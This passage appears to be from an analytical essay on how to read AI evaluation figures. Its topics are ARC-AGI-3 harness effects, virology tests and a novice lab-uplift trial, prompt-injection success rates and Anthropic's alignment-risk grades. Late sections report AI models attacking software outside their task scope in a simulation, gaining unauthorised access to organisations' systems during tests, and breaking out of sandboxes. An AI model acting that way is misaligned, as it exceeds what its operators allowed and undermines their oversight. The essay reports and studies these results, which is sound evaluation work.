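The formula would give 25% to a person who finishes in 40 actions, even though they solved the level just as completely as someone who finished in 20. "Humans solve 100%" means that people managed to finish every game. A typical player would score below 100% on the scale used for models, because the baseline comes from one of the most efficient players. A headline that puts a model's 1% beside a human 100% compares a strict measure of efficiency with a much more lenient measure of completion.

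The squaring also makes a middling score ambiguous. A model could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by matching the baseline on levels worth 62.7% of the total and failing all the others. Readers need the share of levels completed as well as the score to tell these cases apart.

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives OpenAI's new model a score of 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% in another harness, called Provider Adapter. The foundation uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies because it treats them all alike. The Provider Adapter harness let Astra use context-management features that OpenAI had designed. Such features control what a model keeps in view from earlier in a long task, for example by saving notes and discarding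 old material.

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", which fits the 99.9% score but not the 62.7% score. The foundation treated 62.7% as the like-for-like figure and said it wasn't claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence. The news site The Next Web ran the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

That headline goes too far, since a harness can't play the games without a model. But the 37-point difference on one day is too large to ignore, and memory is a plausible explanation. Chang and colleagues found a similar effect on BrowseComp, which tests how well models find obscure information online. Their harness let the model write its findings in a scratchpad and keep only the current step in view. When they switched the scratchpad off, the same model's score fell by 10.7 points.

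The 62.7% score is the better figure for ranking Astra against another company's model, because a rival's score in the Standard harness includes no such help. A customer who would use Astra with OpenAI's own software may get results closer to 99.9%, at least on tasks like these games. The higher figure is also more relevant to anyone worried about what the model can do at its best. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, but it may understate what a model can do if its developer trained it to work with particular memory features.

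### One model, 58.29 and 45.34

Developers often fill a comparison table with scores that other people measured. For the main table in their report, Chang and colleagues ran Rufus-Air and three rivals in their own harness and took the scores of six more models from public sources. Unusually, they explained in an appendix where each public score came from and how the sources disagreed.

The largest disagreement listed is over the score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on Multi-challenge, which tests how well models follow instructions over a long conversation. A report by the chip company NVIDIA gives the score as 58.29, while the benchmark owner's leaderboard gives the same model 45.34.

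| Model | Multi-challenge score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rufus-Air | 65.8 | Amazon's own test |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.29 | NVIDIA's report |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 50.7 | Amazon's own test |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.34 | Benchmark owner's leaderboard |

GPT-OSS-120B ranks ahead of NVIDIA's own Nemotron-3-Super or behind it, depending on the source of the scores. Rufus-Air's lead over GPT-OSS-120B also changes, from about 7 points to about 20. Chang and colleagues printed the lower score for GPT-OSS-120B, which gives the 20-point lead, because they follow a general rule that the owner's leaderboard overrides other sources. The rule is sensible and they disclosed it, but a reader who looks only at the main table won't know that another respectable source gives a much smaller lead.

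In February 2026 the benchmark's owner replaced the judge, the AI model that grades the answers, and altered 54 of the questions. The 45.34 comes from the revised version. The revision may well explain most of the gap, but Chang and colleagues don't claim that it does, and NVIDIA may also have run the model with different settings. A benchmark can change without changing its name, as HLE did when it went from 2,700 questions to 2,500.

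Scores usually differ less when the answers are simple to grade. Chang and colleagues found three scores for another model, Qwen3.5-122B, on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers. The scores ranged from 89.48 to 92.92, a difference of about one problem on the 30-problem test.

They also measured how much one setting can matter. Tau2-Bench tests how well a model handles customer service, with another AI model playing the customer. In the retail section, GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese developer that also made the base for Rufus-Air, scored 57.0% when Claude Sonnet 4 played the customers and 80.7% when Claude Sonnet 5 did. The tasks, tools and judge were the same, so the 23.7-point gain came from changing the model that played the customer.

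Changing the simulated customer affected the models' scores much more than their order. In the telecom section, all four models kept the same order with all three customers. An earlier version of Rufus-Air came first in retail each time, though once by only 0.2 points. In the airline section, the leader changed. A ranking from a single harness can therefore be fairly trustworthy even if another harness would give very different percentages. A ranking that mixes percentages from several harnesses loses that reliability.

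The best solution is to rerun every model in one harness, as Amazon did for three rivals. This costs more and isn't perfectly neutral, because a developer's harness may suit a model that the developer trained with similar software. When nobody can rerun the test, a borrowed score is worth using only if the benchmark version, judge, tools and other settings match.

### The fact to look for

For HLE, a good human baseline would change a reader's view more than another model's score. Researchers could randomly sample questions that had passed an audit and give each one to several specialists in its field who hadn't seen it before. Some virology tests already compare models with specialists in roughly this way. A sample of 200 questions would give a margin of error of about 7 points, which is small enough to tell a score of 40% from one of 80%. If the specialists scored 40% without looking anything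 up, Claude Opus 5.5's 61.4% would be well above expert level on these questions, whereas if they scored 80%, most of the headlines about the "expert frontier" would be fair.

For ARC-AGI-2, the necessary information is already public, and the reader only has to find out whether "human" in a given chart means the average tester or the panel. For Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result, the reader most needs to know which harness was used, because the harness accounts for 37 points. A typical player's score, calculated with the same formula as the model's, would matter almost as much to anyone comparing Astra with people. For GPT-OSS-120B on Multi-challenge, the reader first needs to know the version of the test. Scores of 58.29 before the owner changed the questions and the judge, and 45.34 after, could both be correct, and the difference would not show that the model had become worse.

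## Virology questions and a laboratory trial: when the comparison decides the risk finding

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025, has a measured human score, unlike Humanity's Last Exam. Each question describes a laboratory experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks models' scores, the questions cover knowledge that is necessary for competent lab work and hard to find with a web search. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, but the same practical knowledge could help a vaccine researcher or someone trying to make a weapon, so AI developers treat a high score as a possible warning sign.

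The questions come from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker gets credit only for picking every true statement and no false ones. Blind guessing would succeed about once in 16 attempts with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

Strict scoring also makes competent people look bad. Suppose a question has six statements and a virologist has a 78% chance of judging each one correctly. If her mistakes are independent, she will get the whole question right only about 23% of the time (0.78⁶). Someone with a 91% chance on each statement will score about 57%.

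Those invented scores are close to the real ones. SecureBio recruited 36 virology experts, who averaged 22.1%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%.

| Who answered | VCT score |
|---|---|
| Experts, average | 22.1% |
| Experts, 78th percentile | 30.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's test | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio's test | 57.8% |

The 48% that TakeoverBench lists for Claude Opus 4.5 is more than twice the expert virologists' average, but a visitor who sees only the score might well conclude that the model failed. The 78th percentile shows that even the better experts scored far below the model. This baseline is more demanding if the experts answered questions from their own specialisms, because a specialist in one family of viruses may know little about growing another. OpenAI's summary doesn't mention whether they did.

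Refusals can lower a model's score, because a model that declines to answer a dangerous-sounding question gets no credit even though it may know the answer. OpenAI also reports a score of 63.1% for Astra, an upper bound that counts every refusal as correct. SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out of the total, which would give Astra about 60% on OpenAI's results. Astra scores well above the experts under all of these methods.

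The test also has different versions. OpenAI used 322 questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 279-question version and leaves out the 172 questions that need images, leaving 107. The experts scored 21.1% on the text questions, almost the same as their average on OpenAI's larger set, but the two sets may not be equally hard for models.

### From answering questions to working at a bench

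A model that outscores virologists on VCT has extensive knowledge of troubleshooting experiments, but it is much less certain that the model could help an untrained person do an experiment. The Beam report describes the test as a measure of knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

VCT is still better evidence than some other biology tests. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, finds it more challenging and less artificial than ProtocolQA, in which test-takers look for errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. A real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Epoch AI also compares many questions in WMDP, another test of dangerous knowledge, to a science quiz.

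Testing whether models help beginners in practice requires putting beginners in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

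A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without their usual safety classifiers. The researchers had chosen these models partly for their VCT scores. The other 76 had the internet but no language models. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

| Result | With models | Internet only |
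|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among people with good attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models made no detectable difference to the main result, completion of the three core tasks. One more success in the first group would have made the two rates nearly equal.

### What 5.2% would have meant by itself

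The 76 people without models are a *control group*. They had the same laboratory, tasks and time as the others, so their result of 6.6% is the trial's baseline, an estimate of what the others would have achieved without models.

Without a control group, readers could have drawn two opposite conclusions from the 5.2% success rate. One is that AI can take one beginner in twenty through the core steps of making a virus. This assumes that none of the four people who succeeded would have done so without a model, but five people in the control group did. The other is that AI doesn't help, because 95% of the people who had it failed. But if only 1% of people could have succeeded with the internet alone, 5.2% would have been a fivefold increase.

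The cell culture result would have been even easier to misread without a baseline. Among novices, 69% of those with AI learned the laboratory skill, compared with 55% of those without it. The 69% figure alone would sound alarming.

Predictions would have been a poor substitute for the control group. In a companion survey, biologists and skilled forecasters expected 27.0% of people with models and 12.0% of people without them to complete the core tasks. The control group did only about half as well as predicted, so the tasks were harder than the forecasters had thought. Without that result, the 5.2% completion rate among people with models would have looked like a bad failure by the models compared with the predicted 27.0%.

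The participants also had difficulty judging how much the models helped. Between the second week and the eighth, people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that the models were helping. Each participant experienced only one condition and had to imagine the other, like Hsee's students who saw only one dictionary. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

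### The 1.4-fold estimate

Four successes against five is weak evidence that the models had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. The ratio of the two success rates, 5.2% and 6.6%, is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

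The team then used a statistical model to combine the results of all five tasks and estimate how much language models would help with a "typical" task of this kind. They estimated that language models would multiply the success rate by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the core tasks by coincidence.) If 20% of novices could do a task with the internet alone, about 28% could do it with a language model too, but anything from 15% to 52% is plausible.

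Under the statistical model, the probability of some benefit is 85.5%, but the interval includes 1, so the estimate doesn't rule out zero benefit or slight harm. The researchers devised this analysis after the trial, so the estimate deserves less confidence than a planned result. It also covers only one task in the process. For the core sequence, the same analysis gives 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

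Other results also suggest a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps aren't independent evidence, since anyone who reached a late step had already completed the earlier ones, but the pattern is hard to explain if the models were useless.

The upper limit of 2.62 is reassuring only for the conditions of the trial. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, and simplified some of the work. They warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill in using them will improve. They also suggest that a high VCT score didn't lead to a clear gain because experts write the questions in technical language. An expert who uses a model also knows what to ask and can often recognise a wrong answer, while a novice may be able to do neither.

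OpenAI had run an earlier study with a control group, but it tested written answers instead of laboratory work. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, 100 biology experts and students answered questions about creating a biological threat, using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. A blog post about the study was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, but the study didn't rule out a small benefit.

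### Righetti's complaint about missing experts

Luca Righetti, later a senior author on the laboratory trial, argued in 2024 that OpenAI's biology results lacked the comparisons they needed. OpenAI had just released o1-preview and rated its risk in this area as "medium". By OpenAI's definitions, the model could help trained experts plan an attack but couldn't meaningfully help a novice, because it couldn't replace hands-on laboratory skills. A "high" rating would have obliged OpenAI to add safeguards before release.

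OpenAI was still developing a laboratory study, so it relied on three multiple-choice tests. In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), Righetti argued that these tests could support the "medium" rating only if o1-preview clearly failed them and they were clearly easier than helping a novice. He looked for expert scores to compare with the model's.

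| Test | o1-preview | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 81% | about 79%, with the internet |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 69% | no score reported |
| Cloning Scenarios | 39% | 60% |

On ProtocolQA the model did about as well as the experts, a comparison that OpenAI's report left out and Righetti found in the test makers' own work. On the tacit knowledge test, which covers practical details that published papers tend to omit, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the model's 69% was good or bad. The model was clearly behind the experts only on Cloning Scenarios, but the makers of that test designed it to measure whether models could assist professional biologists, so a model could fail it and still be useful to a beginner.

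Righetti concluded that he couldn't tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and he doubted that OpenAI could either. He didn't claim that the model was dangerous, and he credited the company with publishing enough detail for him to check.

Expert scores can help show whether one test is harder than another. In the comments, the creator of BioLP-bench, another biology test, complained that tests of supposedly similar skills gave inconsistent results. The reply was that BioLP-bench might simply be harder, since experts and o1-preview had both scored about twice as high on ProtocolQA. Greater difficulty explains only part of the inconsistency. GPT-4o and an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar scores on ProtocolQA (53% and 48%), but on BioLP-bench GPT-4o scored 17% and Claude only 7%.

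OpenAI's next report, on the full version of o1, included the missing expert scores for the tacit knowledge test, though it is unclear whether Righetti's criticism was the reason. The median expert got 57%, and the experts' consensus, which takes their most common answer to each question, got 80%. The consensus score describes a group, much as the panel result does for ARC-AGI-2. By these figures, o1-preview's 69% was well below the experts as a group but well above a typical expert, so Righetti had been right to suspect that it might match expert performance.

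The report on o1 also compared the model's long written answers with some of the best answers from experts who had used the internet. A version of o1 without safety training gave answers that judges preferred for accuracy 75% of the time.

Trials with control groups remained rare. In a July 2025 survey of seven developers, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic with running one. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without Claude. With groups that small, one unusually capable person could noticeably change the result.

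### How the 2026 reports reach a finding

By September 2026, OpenAI was using expert scores as thresholds. It treats a model as "High" risk in biology if the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It checks this with four written tests and other evidence. The table gives the results for GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | Threshold | Where the threshold comes from | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as right |
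|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 experts | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 experts | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | Experts' consensus | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 experts | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four results as above the threshold and, as a precaution, treats Astra as High. It says laboratory studies may eventually change this conclusion.

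The tacit knowledge result depends on the refusals. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and apparently refused another 16. If it knew all 16 answers, its score would be 90%. If it knew none and guessed among the four options for each, its score would be about 70%, below the consensus but still above the median expert. A reader who saw only "63.3%, threshold 80%" would reach the opposite finding from OpenAI's.

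The expert thresholds are also less precise than their decimal places would indicate. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best person's score, so replacing two or three of the experts could shift it by several points. That probably doesn't matter for VCT, where Astra scores 25 points above the threshold, but it could for a model closer to it.

For the "Critical" level, OpenAI asks whether a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the work without human intervention. In its four current tests for this level, models predict the results of biological experiments. OpenAI set a threshold for each test with advice from outside experts, including a survey of 14 of them for three of the tests, and admits that choosing a number was difficult. Astra did not reach any of the four thresholds, so OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the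 model as Critical.

In one of these tests, Astra scored 0.528 on a scale where 1 means that the model ranked all the results in the right order. A reader could call this score safe because it is below the threshold of 0.600, stagnant because it is almost identical to the previous model's 0.529, or impressive because it is far above the 0.288 from a simple method that uses a freely available protein model.

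Anthropic relies more on comparisons with its own earlier models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern the synthesis of known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel ones. One reason is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests. Another is that Opus 5.5 still had several weaknesses that had led Anthropic to rule out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. These weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human expertise.

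Anthropic had used similar reasoning in July for Claude Opus 5, which it judged to pose no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, a blog post on the model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz finds this sensible in principle, because if Mythos 5 didn't cross a threshold and Opus 5 is about as capable, Opus 5 doesn't cross it either. He also notes that Opus 5 looked slightly better than Mythos 5 on virology.

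The finding on Opus 5 relies on the earlier finding on Mythos 5, which is its weak point. According to a copy of the Mythos 5 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If Mythos 5 was in fact over the CB-2 threshold, a model that merely equals it is too. This is a version of the ratcheting problem that McCaslin and colleagues describe. The argument for Opus 5.5 is somewhat stronger because it cites persistent weaknesses as well as the similarity to Mythos 5.1.

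The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on an updated threshold for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons, so "not CB-2" may not mean exactly the same thing in September as it did in June.

### Choosing the comparison

A control group with internet access is still the best comparison for measuring how much a model helps novices, and the laboratory trial showed how wrong predictions based on expertise can be. But such trials are slow and expensive. The models in this one were more than a year old when OpenAI released Astra, so it is only weak evidence about current models.

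Comparing a model with experts is much quicker than running a laboratory trial, and developers can repeat it for every release. It is most informative when a model does badly. A model that falls well short of experts on a test clearly easier than coaching a beginner probably can't coach a beginner. Doing well on such a test is only weak evidence that a model can, as the trial suggests, so OpenAI is right to describe its High rating as a precaution. For novel weapons, where the likely users are experts, the relevant control group would be experts working without the model.

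A comparison with an earlier model can show whether risk has probably increased. When the US and UK government AI safety institutes tested o1 in 2024, they compared it with four other models. NIST, the US standards agency, stressed that these comparisons were meant only to assess relative improvement. A comparison with an earlier model can't establish that either model is safe without good independent evidence about the earlier one.

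Thresholds from an expert panel are useful because a developer can set them before seeing a model's score. But they are opinions about what would be worrying, and such opinions can be wrong. Forecasts of how much the models would help people in the trial, for example, were far too high. A panel might set its thresholds too low if it overestimates how much models can help people, or too high if it underestimates this.

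A larger trial would settle more than another panel. Researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group, over three times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate. A smaller trial should also be informative if researchers measure how far each person gets, instead of only whether they finish.

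## Attack success rates and "low" risk: safety results in system cards

Readers of the laboratory trial could compare its 5.2% with what people achieved without models. Many safety results in model reports have no control group and measure things a system should never do. *Prompt injection* is an attack that hides instructions in something an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the system act for the attacker instead of its user. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacks that work.

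Anthropic and OpenAI both use a prompt injection test from the security company Gray Swan. It checks whether hidden instructions can make an AI agent, a system that acts through software tools, do something harmful, such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments. Both companies report the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the rates that Anthropic published in July. The other two rates are from OpenAI's September report on GPT-6 Astra.

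| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | Anthropic |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Opus 5's rates are also a fair guide to Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test it published. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

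It is harder to compare Astra with Opus 5, because GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 20.0% in Anthropic's results and 27.0% in OpenAI's. The companies may have used different selections of attacks or run the model differently. Still, Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's results, while Astra's was nearly a third of Sol's in OpenAI's, so Opus 5 is probably harder to hijack. OpenAI's 1,810 attacks date from April or earlier, months before Astra's release, so the attackers were probably aiming at other models. Someone who practised on Astra might succeed more than 8.5% of the time.

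### A test without a pass mark

An attack success rate has one obvious reference point, zero, whereas an exam score can be compared with chance, a perfect score and any pass mark the examiner sets. Zero is ideal but rarely the threshold for a decision. A system that ignored every email would score 0% but be useless as an assistant. A buyer has to decide what rate above zero is tolerable, which depends on how many attacks the system will face and how much harm one success would do.

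Suppose an AI office assistant reads 2,000 messages a day, two of which contain an attack. If each attack has a 1% chance of working, one will succeed about every 50 days. That may be acceptable if the assistant only drafts replies for a person to check, but not if it can pay invoices. If the number of attacks rises to 200 a day, about two will succeed every day, though the attack success rate is still 1%.

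An attack success rate depends on the attackers' skill and on the harness. In Gray Swan's test, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic tested the same model as a browser agent without safeguards, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time. That was lower than Sonnet 4.6's 50.7% but much higher than Mythos Preview's 5.9%. Turning on the safeguards cut Opus 4.8's rate to 0.5%.

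A customer should therefore check which safeguards, if any, the product they are buying includes. In an earlier set of Anthropic's browser tests, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones, so a rate described only as "with safeguards" could be either 7.6% or 1.4%.

Comparisons with an earlier model can make the new one look better than it is. OpenAI tests its models against *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get a model to give harmful help. It generated a fixed set of these by training attacker programs against past GPT models, and it acknowledges that this is why the older models do badly on the set. Humanity's Last Exam had a similar bias, since its organisers kept questions that particular models had failed. However, half of OpenAI's prompts came from an attacker program that was not used to train Astra,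 which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise the attacks.

OpenAI also reports some results as robustness, the share of attacks that fail. In its internal prompt injection test, robustness rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, apparently between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. This is a gain of less than four percentage points, but it means the attack success rate fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

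### One attempt or a hundred

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If every attempt has the same chance p of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, over ten attempts and 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, over a hundred. Someone who can automate a hundred attempts is therefore more likely than not to get through a defence that stops 99% of attacks.

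Measured rates usually rise more slowly than this. The next table compares the formula with results for four Claude models, using figures from Schneier, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat. The Opus 4.6 result is for a system without safeguards that operates a computer through its graphical interface.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
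|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The attempts are evidently not independent, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If half the situations in a test are completely safe and each attempt in the other half has a 2% chance of working, the average for one attempt is still 1%, but a hundred attempts succeed in only 43% of situations. Whenever the chance of success varies between situations, repeated attempts succeed less often on average than the formula predicts.

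An attacker who learns from each failure raises the success rate, since the tenth attempt may be much better than the first. OpenAI runs a jailbreak test with attackers that adjust their approach based on the model's answers. The model passes only if it withstands every attempt.

Attacks on different customers aren't independent either. If thousands of companies use the same model, an attack that works on one will probably work on many of the others. There might be no successes for months and then many in a single day, which nobody would expect from an average rate of 1%.

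A rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Astra's 0.21% in OpenAI's internal test is an average over single queries, while its 8.5% in Gray Swan's test is the rate with 15 attempts allowed. The formula converts 0.21% per query to about 3% over 15 attempts, so the number of attempts explains only part of the difference. Gray Swan's attacks were probably also harder to resist.

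### No successes in 129 scenarios

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 0% success rate for attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 test scenarios, but the true rate could still be above zero.

When a test records no successes, a simple approximation called the *rule of three* gives an upper limit for the true rate:

highest plausible rate = 3 / number of trials

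The rule follows from the formula for repeated attempts. If the true attack success rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 independent trials is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 trials with no successes are still consistent with a true rate of about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 129 scenarios with no successes, the upper limit is 2.3%, so as many as one in 43 scenarios of this kind could be vulnerable. A developer would need 3,000 trials without a success to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

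The rule of three accounts for chance, but the limit it gives applies only to the kind of test that was run. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at 1.5%. In the graphical interface, the first attempt against the same model succeeded 17.8% of the time.

### 29.2% against 6.3%

Some safety tests have no attacker and measure what a model does on its own initiative. On 28 September 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test that gave GPT-6 Astra a security task with a limited scope in a simulated computer network. Astra attacked software outside that scope in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block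 such activity.

By itself, 29.2% is alarming but hard to interpret, because the simulation might have led any capable model to do the same. When AISI tested two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an attack in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. So the simulation didn't make an attack inevitable, and the newest model completed one more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The comparison doesn't show why the rate rose. A run counts only if the model completes the attack, so GPT-5.5 may have behaved better or may have lacked the skill. The rate also doesn't measure hesitation. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. After AISI made the limits explicit in the instructions, Astra still completed attacks, but only occasionally.

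The number of runs also matters. For example, the published percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra, 3 by Sol and none by GPT-5.5. The difference between Astra and Sol would be too large to attribute to chance. But by the rule of three, GPT-5.5's true rate could still be as high as about 6%, the same as Sol's observed rate.

OpenAI's own tests of how well models respect limits put Sol and Astra in the opposite order.

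| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an attack outside its task (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacked a decoy outside its task (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning (OpenAI) | 64% | 19% |
| Caused a harmful outcome in office work (OpenAI) | 18.8% | 3.4% |

Taken alone, OpenAI's results suggest that Astra is much better behaved than Sol, while AISI's suggest the reverse. OpenAI's tests cover more situations and are more relevant to people who want help with office work. AISI's result deserves weight because it is independent and the failure is serious. It also shows that Astra's 0% with decoys didn't carry over to another cyber task. OpenAI had warned on 9 September that it might not, noting that the test covered only two planted targets during unusually hard problems.

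The rates in the table don't estimate how often Astra does these things for customers. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the attacks AISI observed. AISI gives simulation awareness as its main limitation, meaning the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs that the network wasn't real. AISI still considers it possible that Astra would attempt the same attacks outside a simulation.

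### From "very low" to "low"

A risk rated "very low" can still be higher than it was for earlier models. Anthropic rates its models for *alignment risk*, which here means the risk of catastrophic harm from a model that acts against its developer's intentions. In June it rated this risk "very low" for Claude Sonnet 5, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. In July it also rated the risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5, "but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", as quoted by Mowshowitz.

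The grade changed from "very low" to "low" with Claude Mythos 5.1 at the start of September and stayed there for Opus 5.5. Anthropic attributes the change to being less certain after incidents in its cybersecurity tests, but a reader comparing Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 would naturally infer that the newer model behaves worse. At the end of July, days after releasing Opus 5, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during such tests. Opus 5 might not have received a "very low" if Anthropic had graded it a month later.

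Meanwhile, models' measured attempts to escape a *sandbox*, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems, became much rarer. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most of the tasks were impossible without escaping.

| Model | Used files or credentials outside the sandbox | Alignment risk |
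|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | very low |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | low |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | low |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | low |

The grade for Mythos 5 is the one Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. The grade got worse while the rate fell by more than 90%. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the incidents were evidence about real systems and the sandbox test was not. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict.

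In the summaries that announce these grades, Anthropic gives no probability for "low" or "very low". It explains the terms mainly by comparison with earlier models and refers readers to its August *Risk Report* for the argument. In that report, Anthropic bases its overall judgement on narrower ones. It judges that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that other protections would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have it.

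Readers can put very different numbers on that argument. The chance that such misalignment exists and that the protections fail is the first probability multiplied by one minus the second. Here are three invented readers:

| Reader | "Very unlikely" | "Somewhat likely" | Chance of both misalignment and failed protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 70% | 0.3% |
| Second | 5% | 60% | 2% |
| Third | 10% | 55% | 4.5% |

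The third reader's answer is 15 times the first's, although none of them has used the words strangely. (The chance of an actual catastrophe would be lower, because a misaligned model might never attempt one.)

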